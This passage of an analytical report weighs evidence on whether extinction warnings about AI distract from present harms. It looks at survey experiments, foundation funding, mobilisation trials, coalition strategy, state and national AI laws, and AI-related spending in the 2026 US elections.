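| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | No |
| | 3 | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | No |
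| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | Narrowly missed |
| | 3 | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | No |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI could do immediate harm. Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 fits the distraction argument. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce it, and judging by its figures, any fall in that group was probably smaller than 0.2 points out of ten. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

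In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. That caution is appropriate, because the experiments tested a single short exposure and can't show what years of such headlines would do. The table also compares people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, whereas in a real newspaper a story about extinction may take the place of one about biased software.

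People rating risks can also express concern about all of them at once, whereas a legislature has limited time to address them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

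### What happened to money and policy after the warnings of 2023

In spring 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Hinton left Google, and leading researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. These warnings provide a rough test of how institutions respond. If the warnings drew money away from groups working on present harms, those groups' grants should have shrunk.

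Funding for work on AI's present harms grew. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That was almost four times as much per year as the foundation's 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The foundation's annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

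These grants are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but not against a slower or smaller effect. Foundations take months to decide, and ChatGPT had made every question about AI more prominent, so the grants might have grown faster without the warnings. The two camps can also draw on a much larger pool of money than each other's budgets. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, estimate that civic groups working on AI safety, from algorithmic bias to extinction, receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding.

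Governments reacted in different ways, and extinction can dominate a particular meeting without dominating policy as a whole. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held days later, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and one was on democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government explained that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms.

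### Which harms move people to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, reported a randomised trial that tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 British adults. The arguments covered subjects such as job loss, surveillance, biased algorithms and extinction. According to the lab's account in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, environmental harm ranked first for willingness to act, job loss much lower and extinction last. Anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety was.

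On the lab's mobilisation index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of 100 suggests that the index measures each argument relative to the best one, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. Such an index can also make small differences look large. If the best argument persuaded only a few more people than no argument did, the gap between 100 and 14 would represent very few people.

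The lab's research plan, published as Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed measuring both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Many people will therefore take a small step, but the overall figure doesn't measure how much any one argument contributed.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages with 1,063 people and also found that extinction was the least effective subject, including in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, whereas in the British trial job loss came well behind environmental harm. The two studies used different messages and measures, so they are stronger evidence that extinction is a relatively ineffective subject than they are for campaigning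 on any particular alternative.

People also don't necessarily act on what worries them most. In the lab's research, job loss was the harm people mentioned most often without prompting. Autonomous weapons and other military AI caused the most concern, according to the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026). Yet environmental harm did most to make people willing to act. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* suggests one reason worry about jobs may not lead to action. Seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects, but they were somewhat less concerned about their own jobs.

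Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. By contrast, any parent can imagine losing a child, and online searches about AI regulation rose in August 2025 after news coverage of a teenager's suicide following conversations with ChatGPT.

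Fear of annihilation has mobilised people before. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War were still within living memory. If that explains the film's influence, a serious AI accident could make warnings of extinction more persuasive than they were in either study.

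A campaign may not need public support. ControlAI, a British group with a team of three, used warnings of extinction to persuade more than 100 members of Britain's parliament to publicly back AI safety measures. A message that fails with most voters may still persuade a legislator who has an hour to hear the argument. But legislators can more easily drop a cause if voters won't notice.

Neither study tested whether people who join a campaign because of jobs or data centres later support work on extinction risk, which is what matters most to people hoping to recruit through present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's published estimates don't settle this either, because they show how extinction headlines affect concern about present harms, not the reverse. A trial could recruit people through different harms and ask them six months later to sign a petition for testing the most powerful models.

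### Whether concern about loss of control has fallen

Some campaigners claim that people are becoming less worried about losing control of AI. They say concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, write that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's, although they also cite polls in which concern about AI harms has declined.

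Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. A single survey can't show a change over two years, so the claim that concern halved in that time must rely on a comparison with an earlier poll. If the two polls used different questions or covered different countries, concern could appear to halve without anybody changing their mind. The fall is unconfirmed until someone shows that both polls used the same question.

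Steady concern about AI is still far from creating political pressure. When Seismic asked people to rank AI against other problems, they put it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A separate survey asked British adults for the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. Only 9% named AI, while 58% named climate change and 42% named nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

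### The case for a broad coalition, and against it

Rogers and colleagues describe a small movement divided between people working on present harms and people working on extinction risk. Local campaigns are also scattered, and an article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) by a member of Social Change Lab contrasts them with the climate movement, which turned separate concerns into a global campaign.

Supporters of a broad coalition expect its members to want many of the same laws. Outside audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections would help both people worried about chatbots' effects on children and people worried about extinction. A coalition would also attract people who reject the extinction argument. Some of them say they would join a movement against visible harms but never one that was only about human survival.

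Britain's Online Safety Act is a precedent for a law that expands beyond the harm that prompted it. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram had shown her. The Act that eventually followed gave the regulator powers over platforms' design as well as their content, and ministers have kept adding to it. But all of these powers concern what reaches users, and extending them to what an AI developer does inside its laboratory would be a much larger step.

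Sceptics fear that a coalition's members will want different things once they have to choose. The campaign against data centres shows why. In a Gallup poll reported by Truthout, 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built near them, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Opponents of data centres most often cited environmental reasons and the lack of local consent. The Stop Data Centers Coalition has more than 500 member organisations, and Seattle adopted a moratorium after its council received over 96,000 emails.

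A moratorium on data centers might slow AI a little by making computing power scarcer, or it might just move construction to another state or country. Building elsewhere would satisfy residents who object to noise and electricity bills but do nothing for people who fear extinction. The same problem arises with job loss. Some researchers hope that unrest over automation could force governments to ban the most advanced AI research, but a union might reasonably accept pay protection and let the research continue.

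A broad coalition may win a law that omits the extreme dangers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a narrow campaign has a 10% chance of securing a law that requires tests of the most powerful models. A broad coalition has a 40% chance of securing some AI law, but only one in five of those laws would include the tests, so its chance of securing them is 8%. It would do better than the narrow campaign only if more than a quarter of its laws included the tests. Someone who cares equally about protecting children and preventing extinction might still prefer the coalition, because its other victories count too.

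### One demand or several

Campaigners can give several reasons for one demand or combine several demands. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, took the first approach. It listed concerns including economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and human extinction. Its only demand was a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden.

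People with such different politics could sign because nobody had to accept all the reasons. A single demand also makes it harder for negotiators to trade away action on the extreme risks, since the demand covers nothing else. But a signatory worried about jobs gets little from it, because firms could go on replacing workers with existing models.

Signing is also easier than campaigning. A supporter wrote in a post, also called *Statement on Superintelligence*, that the task was now to "mobilise a critical mass" of the majority who agreed. Social Change Lab's trial suggests that this may be hard if campaigners stress extinction most.

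The Pro-Human AI Declaration combines demands as well as reasons. *Sign if you agree protect people not Big Tech's profits* (2026), a petition started in August, asks people to support the declaration's five headings: keeping humans in charge, preventing concentrations of power, protecting human experience, preserving agency and liberty, and holding AI companies responsible. Almost anyone uneasy about AI can find something in them to support, but a politician can also claim to support the declaration after passing a law under just one heading. Even a single heading is broad. "Keep Humans in Charge" could mean a doctor reviewing a diagnosis or a ban on systems that nobody can switch off.

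### What legislators passed

California's legislature passed laws on two kinds of AI risk in its 2025 session, which is evidence that legislators can attend to more than one at a time. One law requires companion chatbots to have safeguards for children and for users who talk about suicide. The other, SB 53, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far below extinction, but the dangers the law covers include loss of control.

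The legislature dealt with the two harms in separate laws, so the rules on extreme risks did not depend on negotiations over chatbots. New York adopted a law on powerful models in December 2025. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires annual outside audits.

In Britain, vivid harms have led to faster action than extreme ones. In early 2026, X's chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of real people, including children. The Contentious Politics of AI Network records that the government soon announced it would bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act and make platforms remove abusive images within 48 hours. Meanwhile, the government's promised AI bill made no progress, although 89% of people in one poll wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers.

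The European Union similarly agreed in 2026 to ban AI tools that make intimate images without consent, while postponing its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring. Those rules also concern present harms, so a harm that people can picture may draw attention away from less dramatic present harms as easily as from extinction risk.

Workers have made some gains by campaigning on their own. About 15,000 nurses in New York went on strike in January and February 2026, partly over AI, and won safeguards on its use in their contracts. British artists persuaded the government to retreat from a plan to make it easier to train AI on copyrighted work.

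A coalition may be most useful for defending laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had objected that the freeze would leave children and artists unprotected, while other opponents wanted states to remain free to regulate the most powerful models. They could oppose the freeze together without agreeing on how states should regulate AI. The vote didn't end federal efforts against state AI laws, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

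### AI in the 2026 American elections

Supporters and opponents of stricter AI regulation both put money into the November 2026 election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates in both parties who want stronger rules.

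A candidate's victory with this money is weak evidence of what voters think of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues compare the new funds with the cryptocurrency industry's successful lobbying, and many of that industry's 2024 advertisements never mentioned cryptocurrency. Voters may not know that an advertisement about immigration or the cost of living was paid for because of AI.

Some voters had a more direct choice about data centres. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, Daisy Maldonado ran for local office opposing Project Jupiter, a planned $165 billion data centre, and won her primary in June. Her campaign shows that an AI project can become an election issue, but voting against a data centre doesn't show support for testing powerful models.

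AI had not become a straightforward party issue before the elections. In Gallup's poll, Republicans, Democrats and independents all opposed local data centres. Early in 2026, the White House attacked Republicans in Utah over their proposed AI transparency law, and Florida's Republicans were divided over an AI bill of rights that failed to pass. But the Contentious Politics of AI Network found Democrats increasingly presenting themselves as the party against data centres. If that continues, a safety campaign that joins the data centre movement could gain Democratic support but lose the Republicans it needs to pass a federal law.
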